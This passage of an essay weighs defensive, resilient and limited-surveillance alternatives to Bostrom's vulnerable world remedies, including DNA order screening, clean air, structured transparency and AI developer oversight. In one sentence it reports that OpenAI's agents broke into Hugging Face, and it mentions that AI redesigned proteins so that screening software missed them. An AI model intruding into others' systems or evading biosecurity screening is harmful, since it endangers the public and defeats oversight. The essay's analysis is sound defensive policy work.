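Thiel also has a secular argument, which the essay *EA as Antichrist* sets out. Stagnation leads to conflict because people fight over a fixed quantity of resources. AI appears to be the only technology likely to bring growth soon, so regulating it would put that growth at risk, and people should accept somewhat more danger from new technology in exchange for growth. In a podcast interview quoted in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, he said that global governance of computing power "sounds even worse" to him than the dangers of AI. This is a serious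 argument against slowing technology down, but it does not apply to a remedy meant to let technology continue.

Thiel's own company, Palantir, complicates his position. Reason notes that the columnist Ross Douthat suggested to him that the Antichrist might find the company's surveillance technology useful. Thiel fears a single world state more than he fears the tools it would need, which individual governments are already buying.

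Caplan grants that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. He doubts that humanity is doomed without it, because few problems in the twentieth century turned out to be as intolerable as they seemed to people at the time, and some of the governments that waged total war on poverty starved their own people.

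## The case for defence and resilience instead

People can also make the world harder to harm, so that an attack does limited damage even when nobody stops it in time. In calculations about the apocalyptic residual, police reduce *R*, the number of attackers who get through, while defences raise *K*, the number needed to devastate civilization. The risk depends on the ratio of the two. If stronger hospitals, sturdier power grids and cleaner air meant that it took ten times as many attackers to devastate civilization, the risk would fall as much as if police had stopped nine attackers in ten, without anyone having to wear a camera.

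### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave this view its best-known name, "d/acc", in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or differential. The name plays on "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Buterin agrees that delay leads to a great many deaths, but he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead in the right direction.

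Vitalik Buterin proposes differential technological development, on the further condition that the defences should not give more power to a central authority. For physical safety he rates resilient infrastructure above missile shields, since he expects broken supply chains to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war. To protect against disease he wants air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps, cheap tests, masks, early detection of outbreaks and vaccines that anyone may copy. Balvi, a fund that began with a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, pays for work on most of these and requires the results to be open source.

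In computing, he lists security chips in phones, browsers that keep programs away from a user's files, replacements for passwords, and zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove a fact about themselves, such as their citizenship, without revealing who they are. He treats information separately because reasonable people often disagree about who the attacker is. His examples are prediction markets and Community Notes, the system on the social network X that favours corrections approved by users across the political spectrum.

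Buterin thinks places that are easy to defend tend to stay free. Mountains protected Switzerland and the stateless peoples of highland South-East Asia, whereas the open Eurasian steppe produced conquerors. He made a similar point about island powers in an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*. These are a few selected cases, and mountains have sheltered the Taliban too. Good defences also protect governments that their own people want to remove.

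He rejects unrestrained acceleration because a world that favours attack faces a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody offering protection and then staying in charge permanently. In *d/acc* (2025) he also rejects central control, quoting Bostrom's description of the "freedom tag", mainly because he thinks the centre is often the source of the danger. He says that governments may have funded the research that started the Covid pandemic (its origin is still disputed), that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and that compulsory measures caused a lasting political backlash. But the Covid vaccines owed a lot to central governments, since the United States alone spent more than $10 billion on developing and buying them.

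Buterin does not favour a general slowdown either, because whoever cheats gets ahead. He makes a partial exception for AI. The objection to his first essay that he found most compelling was that if superintelligence was only a few years away, there would be no time to build these defences. He answered that he would first make people legally liable for the harm their AI causes. If this were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received three signatures every week from major international bodies, and the signatures would authorize either all the chips or none.

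That is a form of global governance, though it would monitor chips rather than people. He calls both measures stopgaps because he expects anything that needs a supercomputer today to run on a laptop in about five years.

### A released pathogen, layer by layer

Buterin describes an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Monitoring of sewage and social media has stopped two earlier ones. Pocket devices detect the new virus in the air within a day or so of its sequencing, filters in most buildings slow its spread, and a vaccine is due within weeks. About 60 per cent of people put on a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the pandemic is over in two months. The story is not evidence, but one can calculate what each layer would have to achieve.

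Suppose somebody releases an engineered virus that spreads about as well as the original strain of Covid. Each infected person infects three others (the reproduction number is 3), and each round of infection takes five days. In fifty days, one case becomes about 59,000. The epidemic dies out only if the reproduction number falls below 1.

**Clean air.** Suppose that 60 per cent of infections happen in shared indoor places such as schools, offices and trains, and that cleaner air prevents 80 per cent of those. The reproduction number falls from 3 to 1.56. The epidemic still grows, but one case becomes only about 85 in fifty days. Cleaner air works before anyone knows the virus exists, which is valuable against an attacker who gives no warning. It also works against several airborne pathogens at once.

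Preventing 80 per cent of infections in a room requires removing the virus from its air roughly five times as fast, so a room that now gets the equivalent of two air changes an hour would need ten. Even then, two people talking face to face could infect each other. In 2023 ASHRAE, the American society of heating and ventilation engineers, published a standard for controlling infectious aerosols. Its target for classrooms is 40 cubic feet of clean air per person per minute, about three times the usual minimum, but the standard is voluntary, and many schools miss even the usual minimum. Ultraviolet lamps of a wavelength that seems safe for people in the room could do far more, though few buildings have them. In a 2022 experiment by Ewan Eadie and colleagues, such lamps removed airborne bacteria as fast as 184 extra air changes an hour would have.

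**Detection.** Masks and isolation begin only after a warning. If 60 per cent of people then follow the advice, and each of them becomes 40 per cent less likely to catch the virus and 40 per cent less likely to pass it on, transmission falls to about 62 per cent of its previous level. The reproduction number drops from 1.56 to 0.96, and the epidemic shrinks. Without the clean air it would drop from 3 to 1.85, and the epidemic would keep growing. Sewage monitoring has to detect the virus early, because every five days of delay multiplies infections by 1.56 with clean air and by 3 without it.

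By 2025 the American government's wastewater-monitoring programme covered more than 40 per cent of the country's population, though the administration's budget proposal for 2026 would have cut its funding by about four-fifths. Most of its sites test for a list of known pathogens, so they could miss an engineered one. Detecting an unknown virus requires sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, and the virus makes up only a tiny fraction of it. SecureBio, an American nonprofit, does this at a small number of sites. Sewage monitoring is also surveillance, but each sample mixes the waste of thousands of people and so reveals little about any one of them.

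**Vaccines.** The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund, wants a vaccine to be ready within a hundred days of a new threat, which is twenty rounds of infection. In that time, new cases per round would grow about 7,300-fold at a reproduction number of 1.56, but only 6.7-fold at 1.1. A vaccine therefore arrives in time only if the other layers have kept the epidemic from growing much. Clean air also reduces the share of people who need to be vaccinated. If the vaccine blocked half of all transmission, immunizing about 72 per cent of people would end an epidemic with a reproduction number of 1.56, but immunizing everybody would not end one with a reproduction number of 3.

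The first volunteer received a Covid vaccine 66 days after scientists published the virus's genome, but it took about eleven months for a vaccine to pass a large trial and be authorized. In February 2025 researchers in Uganda were able to begin an Ebola vaccine trial four days after the government declared an outbreak, because they already had a candidate vaccine for that species of virus. But in August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, the kind that developers can redesign fastest.

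None of the three layers yet does what the example requires, and the example is not the worst case. If the reproduction number were 6, about that of the Delta variant, the same measures would reduce it only to 1.9. Even perfect behaviour by the 60 per cent who cooperate would reduce it only to 1.25. For the rest of the plan to work again, air cleaning would have to prevent 95 per cent of infections in the places where 80 per cent of them occur. An attacker might also be able to choose a pathogen more contagious than Delta.

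Still, this defence has an advantage over preventive policing, which fails against this kind of weapon if it misses a single release. If clean air and quick isolation keep the reproduction number below 1, an outbreak shrinks wherever it starts, and ten releases are not much worse than one. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would stop some attackers earlier, but the plan does not depend on stopping all of them.

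The obstacle is largely funding. Clean air in a school protects people who never enter it, so the school has little reason to pay for all of it. Buterin admits that avoiding central control makes funding harder, because it rules out many of the usual ways to make a business profitable. He favours "quadratic funding", in which a central pot tops up private donations until a project receives the square of the sum of their square roots. A hundred people who give a dollar each direct $10,000 to a project, while one person who gives $100 directs only $100. He says this can become a popularity contest in practice, neglecting useful work that the public never sees. The larger question is how markets would have to change to pay for the right technologies. The physicist Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) pointed out that Buterin's first essay left this open, and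 experiments with small grants have not answered it.

### What happens when both sides grow stronger

Defence also has to keep up as attackers improve. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. They used contest success functions, which give the attacker's chance of winning for each combination of investments. In simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws, growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call "OD-scaling", for offensive-then-defensive.

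A simplified version of the software case shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders search for them independently and equally well, and defenders immediately fix any they find. Attackers can then use only the flaws that they find and defenders miss.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attackers can use |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 9 |
| 50 per cent | 25 |
| 90 per cent | 9 |
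| 99 per cent | 1 |
| 99.9 per cent | 0.1 |

A tool that raises the share of a program's flaws that attackers and defenders each find from 10 to 50 per cent makes the program much less safe, but one that raises both shares from 50 to 99 per cent makes it much safer. AI that finds flaws is such a tool. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought their result might help explain the effects of AI that mainly scales up existing capabilities.

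Software in 2026 seems to be in the dangerous middle of the table. In April, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model first to companies that maintain important software, so that they could fix the flaws before attackers had a comparable model. This is an example of differential technological development. But Anthropic also said that developers had patched fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws. The company had an interest in making its announcement impressive, though it had less reason to publicise how few flaws had been fixed. Three months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

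Repair may speed up too. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. But a patch protects only the machines that install it. If a program has 100 flaws and attackers and defenders each find 99 per cent of them, attackers can use 99 on an unpatched machine and only one on a patched machine. A browser that updates itself overnight can therefore reach the safe end of the curve, while an old hospital scanner or a cheap router probably cannot. Governments could do more about this by requiring manufacturers to supply updates than by monitoring hackers.

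Improving defence a little could make states worse off in a world that strongly favours attack. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they have to arm heavily to deter each other and the wars that do happen are large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and do little damage. This is a weak argument against defences such as clean air, because the model applies more to Bostrom's Type-2a dangers than to terrorism, and its prediction of short wars that do little damage does not fit a nuclear exchange.

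### Danger without an attacker

A civilization can also collapse without anybody attacking it. Researchers pay most attention to single causes of catastrophe, such as an asteroid or a pandemic, because they are easy to picture. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), Manheim considers failures caused by complicated systems depending on one another. According to the EA Forum's page *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises*, the hypothesis is that if technology develops indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. If that is right, Manheim argues, a fragile world is one kind of vulnerable world.

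The hypothesis has the same weakness as Bostrom's. With any constant risk, collapse becomes almost certain over a long enough period, so it is more useful to ask whether the risk is growing quickly. Still, the mechanism is real. If a system needs a thousand parts, and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of working through the year, the chance that all of them do is only 37 per cent. Give each part one independent spare and the chance rises to 99.9 per cent. The spares need to be independent because one from the same factory or with the same software may fail on the same day as the original. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world.

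Preventive policing does nothing about this kind of danger because there is no plot to discover. Global governance might help if it made states keep reserves, but it might also remove the variety that keeps one mistake from spreading everywhere. Bostrom says that a world government would create a single point of failure. The natural remedy is slack, meaning spare capacity, stocks and more than one way of doing essential things. Slack costs money every year, and a company without it can undercut its rivals until a shock comes. Fragility therefore resembles a Type-2b problem, in which many small, sensible savings add up to a disaster.

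Some preparations look cheap. In *Resilience to Global Catastrophes*, a talk at an Ethereum conference, Denkenberger and Yesh (2024) proposed foods that producers could scale up quickly after a nuclear war, backup satellite communications, and ways to keep essential services running during an extreme pandemic. They said little work had been done on any of these. Such measures would help whether the cause was an attack, an accident or a volcano, so their value depends much less on whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true.

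### Looking into the urn

Ćirković thinks Bostrom treats invention as too random, and that it makes more sense to steer invention away from dangerous technologies, Bostrom's "black balls", than to police the results. He proposes a map of possible technologies like the "tech tree" of a strategy game, in which each invention unlocks others. Researchers would draw it by combining expert surveys, patent analysis and simulations, using methods that weigh conflicting criteria and allow for vague judgements. People would then assess the risks of each branch before anybody reached it. Engineers already make maps like this for single industries, such as mining and aerospace.

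Critics might say that the space of possible technologies is too complicated to map. Ćirković replies that people have often been wrong about what was impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte said that nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of, Orville Wright that no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris, and John von Neumann, in 1949, that computers had reached their limits. But these examples are also discouraging for a project that consists of technological forecasts, since all three men were clever, and Wright and von Neumann were wrong about technologies they had helped to create.

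A footnote in Ćirković's paper offers a better test. H. G. Wells described atomic warfare in a 1914 novel that influenced Szilard, who conceived the chain reaction nineteen years later. A map made in 1914 could therefore have included atomic bombs. But it could not have shown whether they would need plutonium or only glass and a battery, and that difference determined whether the ball was grey or black. Physicists found out only by doing the research that a cautious mapmaker might have wanted to stop. Mapping is likely to work better close to what people already know, where it can show, for example, that cheaper uranium enrichment would be dangerous.

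His other proposal is to reduce the apocalyptic residual by countering totalitarian ideologies, which he believes radicalize many of its members (the Ye Wenjie effect). He points out that the residual's membership changes all the time, so policy can affect the experiences that bring people into it. By Bostrom's reckoning, though, halving the residual would achieve little, and combining that with defences that doubled the number of attackers needed would achieve only about twice as much. Ćirković accepts that his measures may not be enough and presents them as additions to Bostrom's. Defending open societies against totalitarian movements is worth doing for other reasons, and it does not require watching the whole population.

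### Where defence runs out

Bostrom recommends work on defences such as disease monitoring, public health and air filters. But he argues against relying on them, because they cannot give lasting protection where "destruction has the advantage even at technological maturity", the stage at which people can control nature almost as well as the laws of physics allow. In his "easy nukes" scenario, a city might never have an affordable defence against a bomb in a suitcase. Better filters would then protect against pathogens for a time but leave civilization open to the bomb.

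A biological example might be mirror life, bacteria built from molecules that are mirror images of the natural ones. In 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and recommended that nobody create them. Defences such as clean air in schools would not protect forests and crops. Researchers are probably many years from making mirror bacteria, so for now restraint by a few laboratories could prevent the danger, though restraint gets harder as more laboratories become able to do the work.

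Buterin has suggested that strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another, as it has in past warfare. This is true of armies, because a commander can choose to fight where he is strong. The argument is much less convincing for the apocalyptic residual, since an attacker can also choose the domain, and perfect computer security would not stop a biological virus.

A better answer is that nobody knows whether mature technology will favour attack or defence, and that uncertainty affects Bostrom's remedy as well. Technology that makes attacks easier might also make them easier to hide, for instance if a machine could do the work out of sight of any camera. Preventive policing is itself a defence, so attackers might eventually defeat it too. It would also have to work almost perfectly from the first day, whereas clean air, patched software and food reserves help even when only partly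 in place. They would be useful even if no black ball ever appeared, because they also protect against ordinary influenza, criminals and bad harvests.

Bostrom can still argue that his system is meant for weapons against which nothing else works, and he may well be right about "easy nukes". But he expects black balls to come first of all from biotechnology. Defence has the most to offer against airborne pathogens, because an epidemic that cannot sustain itself dies out even if nobody finds the person who started it.

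## Limited and accountable forms of monitoring and governance

Governments could monitor only the few places that a dangerous project has to pass through, which policy writers call chokepoints. Or they could monitor everybody but divide the information, and the power to use it, among so many people that abuse would be difficult. Bostrom recommends monitoring chokepoints as a practical start, and he hopes that divided control could make general surveillance safer.

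### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists who need a particular stretch of DNA usually order it from a company, which makes the molecule from the sequence they send. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, a company that screens its orders first compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It then checks whether the customer is suspicious, and fulfils, delays or rejects the order. An order for a smallpox protein gene should produce a match, and the company would then ask who the customer was and what the gene was for, since a vaccine laboratory might have a good reason to want it.

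Customers consent to screening when they order DNA. The company sees all the orders they place with it, the government sees only the orders that raise an alarm, and the screening doesn't cover people who don't buy DNA.

Companies began screening orders for synthetic DNA voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its account in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private organizations wrote the first screening software a few years later, and the US health department issued guidance in 2010, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that allowed laboratories with federal life-science grants to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis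 Screening*). Suppliers could choose their own software, according to guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, but had to check each stretch of 200 nucleotides. President Trump ordered a replacement for the framework in May 2025, and it appeared on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late.

The new policy is much stricter. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, using software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test the software and the suppliers with mock attacks. A laboratory that breaks the rules can immediately lose its funding and be barred from new funding for up to five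 years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The shorter minimum length makes it harder to hide a dangerous gene by splitting it into small pieces, but it probably also causes more false alarms, because harmless relatives of a pathogen share many short stretches of its DNA.

Some laboratories now own benchtop machines that print DNA, which could let them bypass the suppliers. Bostrom suggested that a few closely monitored companies should provide synthesis as a service, and that not everybody should be able to buy a machine. The American policy allows the machines but requires them to run only jobs that a verified screener has authorized, apart from limited offline use.

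The policy's main gap is that it binds only people who take federal research money. Companies, private laboratories and individuals can still buy DNA from suppliers that check nothing, and a supplier that serves only these customers has little reason to pay for checks. Firms that run checks therefore have to compete with firms that don't, which helps to explain why leaders of American DNA companies joined the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI in the open letter that FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced. Bills to cover the whole market are before both houses of Congress. Until one passes, a later president can change the policy, and NIST's part in it depends on annual funding. The policy has no expiry date, but the government has to review it at least every four years.

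Other countries have the same gap or a larger one. ChinaTalk reports that about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, and one lax supplier anywhere can give buyers everywhere a way around screening. Britain has only issued guidance, though The Straits Times reported in *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* that ministers were considering a legal duty to screen. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers who want American customers would have to follow them. This seems plausible for large exporters, but it would not affect a small supplier that sells only at home.

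Screening has also performed badly in tests. With the FBI's approval, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In October 2025, researchers reported in *Science* that AI could redesign proteins so that screening software missed them. The software's makers released fixes before the paper appeared, but such updates need continued funding, as Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out.

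*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a funder. More than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent of suppliers screened, and nine in ten of those recognized a dangerous order, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would succeed 28 per cent of the time. If Bostrom is right to spread probability evenly over the number of attackers it takes to devastate civilization, stopping 72 per cent of attempts would remove only 9 to 18 per cent of the risk. An attacker who knew which suppliers were careless would always succeed, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers unsure which ones are.

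### Vetting laboratory staff

The United States already vets people who work with the most dangerous pathogens. Staff need FBI clearance, which lasts at most three years, and laboratories must assess the suitability of anyone with access to the most dangerous of these pathogens. The employer and the government learn about a person's criminal record and sometimes their mental health. People accept this by taking the job, and the monitoring largely ends when they leave it.

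The main case for vetting comes from the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax at an army laboratory for two decades. He died in 2008 before any trial, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. A separate panel, led by a psychiatrist, reviewed his medical records and concluded that his history should have disqualified him from working there. If the FBI was right, better vetting could have prevented the attack, but only if someone had read his psychiatric records. Reading such records is a serious intrusion, though it would affect thousands of people rather than billions.

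Bostrom suggests a related measure for a world where mass destruction is easy. If unreliable indicators made someone slightly suspicious, the state might bar that person from the equipment and materials needed for an attack instead of imprisoning them. Losing access to a laboratory would harm an innocent person much less than imprisonment. But this works only if the dangerous materials are scarce, and the state would still have to collect enough information about everyone to decide whom to suspect.

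### Overseeing the companies that train the largest models

AI development can be monitored through the few companies that can afford the largest training runs. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and it requires the developer to assess the dangers and report serious incidents. A California law of 2025 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, gives them fifteen days to report critical incidents, and protects employees who warn the authorities. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluation would also let outsiders see the companies' internal tests and records.

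Rules aimed at a few AI developers can increase the monitoring of millions of people, even if the government does not watch users itself. Leading developers run software that checks conversations for requests such as help with biological weapons, and holding them responsible for misuse gives them a reason to check more. The police can then ask for the records. Lawmakers who wanted to avoid this increase in monitoring would have to limit how long companies keep conversations and when they may hand them over.

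Governments will have to revise these thresholds as training gets cheaper. Because each revision is a political decision, the oversight could lapse through neglect or expand to cover every university.

### Dividing the power to look

If chokepoints are not enough, a state might monitor everyone under strict controls. Bostrom calls his version of this "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would receive only the information she legitimately needed, with names removed where possible. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to building a surveillance system that is both effective and somewhat resistant to abuse.

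Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, define structured transparency more generally, as the extent to which a system enforces preset standards about who should be able to know what, when they should know it, and what they should be able to do with it. The secret ballot is an old example, because everyone learns the result but nobody learns how anyone else voted. A bomb-sniffing dog is another, because it shows whether a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is inside.

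"Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency" divides the problem of controlling how information is used into five parts, which are easy to apply to a surveillance camera. "Input privacy" would let software analyse a recording without any operator seeing it. "Output privacy" would prevent an officer who received an alert from working out anything else about the person from it. "Input verification" would prove that the recording came from a real camera, and "output verification" that the software had run the agreed check on it. "Flow governance" concerns who has the authority to change the arrangement. It is the most important part for Bostrom's purposes, because a ruler who could rewrite the check could misuse the system without breaking its encryption.

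Trask and colleagues give three reasons why sensitive information is hard to control. Anyone who receives it can copy it. It also comes bundled with other information, so a driving licence that proves a person's age also reveals their address, and a video that shows where a suspect was also shows everyone else in the frame. People can appoint an overseer to prevent misuse, but the overseer then knows more than anyone else and needs oversight too. Trask and colleagues think cryptography can greatly reduce the second and third problems, but that the first can never truly be solved.

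A cryptographic method that Adi Shamir published in 1979 could be used to require several people's consent before anyone views surveillance recordings. The key to the recordings is a number, which the designer marks on the vertical axis of a graph. The designer then draws a sloping straight line through it and gives each of three keyholders a different point elsewhere on the line. One keyholder alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through his point could cross the axis anywhere. Any two can draw the line and read off the key. With more complicated curves, the designer can require any five keyholders out of seven, or any other number.

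If five of the seven keyholders must agree and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least five are corrupt is about 1 in 5,700. But if each also has a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable in an emergency, the police would fail to get the key in about 2.6 per cent of genuine cases, far more than the 1 in 1,000 that Bostrom's standard of near-perfect policing allows. Requiring only three keyholders swaps the two figures, so delay becomes very rare but the chance of abuse rises to about 2.6 per cent. Making the system harder to abuse therefore makes it slower to use, at least if people have to approve each search. The independence of the keyholders matters even more, since a government that could appoint all seven would not need to corrupt any of them.

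Apple designed a limited form of monitoring in 2021. Its software would have compared photographs that people uploaded to its cloud with a list of known images of child sexual abuse. Apple would have learned nothing about an account until about thirty photographs matched, and every image on the list had to come from child-safety organizations in at least two countries. The main difficulty was who would control the list, more than the encryption. Critics objected that a government could order Apple to add other images, such as political ones, and nobody could guarantee that this would not happen. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022, and its head of user privacy later wrote that scanning for one kind of content opens the door to bulk surveillance.

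The same methods suit narrower tasks better. SecureDNA, a nonprofit, screens DNA orders without learning customers' sequences and without showing anyone its list of dangerous sequences, which an attacker could use. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applies the idea to AI governance. For example, an evaluator might test a company's model without receiving a copy of it and without the company seeing the test questions.

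Trask and colleagues mostly leave aside which information flows are good, because communities with different values will disagree about this. Their tools would enforce a bad choice of flows as effectively as a good one. Trask and colleagues also warn that some of the tools can make people less accountable.

### A jury of a hundred

Bostrom's citizen jury would forward a suspicious recording to the authorities only if at least ten of a hundred randomly chosen viewers thought it deserved investigation. This would take the decision to forward recordings away from officials.

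If jurors judge independently and 2 per cent of the population would find a recording suspicious, the chance that ten or more of the hundred jurors do is about 1 in 29,000. That chance rises to about 3 per cent if the share of the population is 5 per cent, to 55 per cent if it is 10 per cent, and to 99.8 per cent if it is 20 per cent. The jury would therefore protect people very well from a single malicious official, but hardly at all from a prejudice shared by a fifth of the population. It would also miss anything that only specialists could recognize. If 2 per cent of people knew enough biology to see that a man at a bench was making a weapon, the jury would almost always let him carry on.

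The jury would also create a danger in a world like "easy nukes", because any recording of somebody actually building a bomb would show a hundred strangers how to do it. If the software flagged five minutes of each person's recordings a month, everyone in the world, including children, would also have to do about a hundred hours of jury service a year.

Tagging only "individuals of heightened concern" would avoid most of this labour. But the people on the list would not have consented, so it matters who could put them on it and how they could get off. America's No Fly List is a discouraging precedent. Police arrested Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, at San Francisco airport in 2005 because her name was on the list. A court did not establish until 2014 that an FBI agent had put her there by filling in a form wrongly. A fair system would at least tell people that they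 were on the list, let them appeal to a judge and remove them after a fixed period unless the state renewed its case. Anyone made to wear a tag would know they were listed, though this would also warn real plotters.

### Citizens who watch the watchers

The science fiction writer David Brin thinks people should make surveillance mutual instead of trying to prevent it. In *The Transparent Society* (1998) he imagined two cities with cameras on every lamp post. In one city the pictures go only to the police, while in the other any citizen can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Crime is rare in both, but only people in the second can see what the police are doing. Brin expected the powerful to have cameras whatever the law said, so he thought ordinary people's best protection was being able to watch the powerful in return.

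Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, argued in *Wired* in 2008 that proposals for citizens and governments to watch each other ignore differences in power. When a police officer asks to see a man's identity card, the officer can look him up in official databases and detain him. The man gains very little from seeing the officer's card. If both sides become more visible, the stronger side gains more, so Schneier wanted openness for governments and privacy for individuals.

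Recordings by citizens can help hold officials to account. In May 2020 the Minneapolis police reported that George Floyd had died after a "medical incident". A teenager's video showed an officer kneeling on his neck, and it helped convict the officer of murder. But cameras alone seem to change little. In Washington, DC, researchers randomly assigned body cameras to some of more than 2,000 officers and found no detectable effect on officers' use of force or the number of complaints against them. The teenager's video mattered because courts and voters could act on it. Under a government that controlled the courts, citizens might watch an abuse and still be unable to do anything about it.

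Brin's system would also be a poor defence against a black ball. If everyone could watch every laboratory and workshop, anyone could learn the dangerous technique, and plotters could study the police. A state could exempt those places, but officials would then decide what the public could see. Brin's idea is more useful as a check on narrow monitoring systems. An agency that screens DNA orders could publish how many it flagged, how many it passed to the police and how many of those led to a prosecution, without revealing any sequence or customer.

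### Agencies with one job

States face a similar choice between narrow and general powers. Bostrom's global authority would have to settle any dispute that might otherwise devastate civilization, whereas a single-domain agency would have the right to inspect one kind of technology and no power over anything else.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is a monitoring agency with limited powers. Any member state can demand a short-notice inspection of another, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote against it within twelve hours. The inspected state may cover up sensitive equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. Each state consents once, by joining, and can withdraw on 90 days' notice. The right to withdraw protects members if the agency exceeds its powers, but it also allows a state that is violating the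 rules to leave. No state had demanded such an inspection by 2025, so the procedure remains untested. Trask and colleagues mention that researchers are drawing on cryptography to verify nuclear warheads without revealing their design, which could make states more willing to admit inspectors.

A corrupt inspectorate for one technology could harm that industry, but it would have no army and no authority over courts or newspapers. It would therefore be a much smaller threat to freedom than a world government. However, someone has to identify the danger before anyone can create the agency, and Bostrom worries about the technologies that nobody has identified.

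The most demanding recent proposals of this kind for AI come from MIRI. The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would have an international body monitor any group of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s, hardware worth a few hundred thousand dollars. That would bring many universities and small companies under inspection. Barnett and Scher would keep a halt in place until researchers were justifiably confident that they could continue without risking catastrophe, which they say could take decades. This is reasonable given the danger they fear, but the monitoring body's own experts would probably have a large say in when its powers ended.

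The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a system centred on the United Nations. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work, with contributors from Alibaba, Tencent and many universities. The report puts more weight on poorer countries' representation and equal access to AI, and it criticizes export controls. The United Nations has already decided to create a regular global dialogue on AI and a scientific panel, which can summarize the evidence but cannot carry out inspections. China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

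Nathan Sears, whose idea of "existential security" Hobson and Corry criticized, relied less on any agency than on states restraining themselves because their rivalry could destroy any of them. This needs no world government or surveillance of citizens, but a state can end its restraint whenever it likes. It applies mainly to Type-2a dangers, since restraint between governments does nothing to stop an individual. Sears's later research is discouraging. It found that great powers often fail to treat threats to all humanity as such because rivalry usually leads them to see those threats as matters of national security.

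### What partial measures leave uncovered

Bostrom objects that limited measures protect against only some scenarios, and perhaps only for a time. Each measure covers only some types of vulnerability, which supports his objection.

| Measure | What it could help to stop | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Biological attacks by people who have to order DNA (Type-1) | State weapons programmes, natural pathogens, and weapons that need no DNA |
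| Vetting of laboratory staff | Attacks by insiders (Type-1) | Everybody else, once the technique becomes easy |
| Oversight of large AI developers | Hidden flaws (Type-0) and races between the companies it covers (Type-2a) | Published models, cheaper training, and states that refuse |
| Tags for listed people | Attacks by known suspects (Type-1) | People whom nobody suspects |
| General monitoring with divided control | Many Type-1 attacks, if approval is fast enough | Races between states, and abuses that the keyholders approve |
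| A single-domain agency | Arms races or shared pollution in one field (Type-2a and Type-2b) | Every other field |

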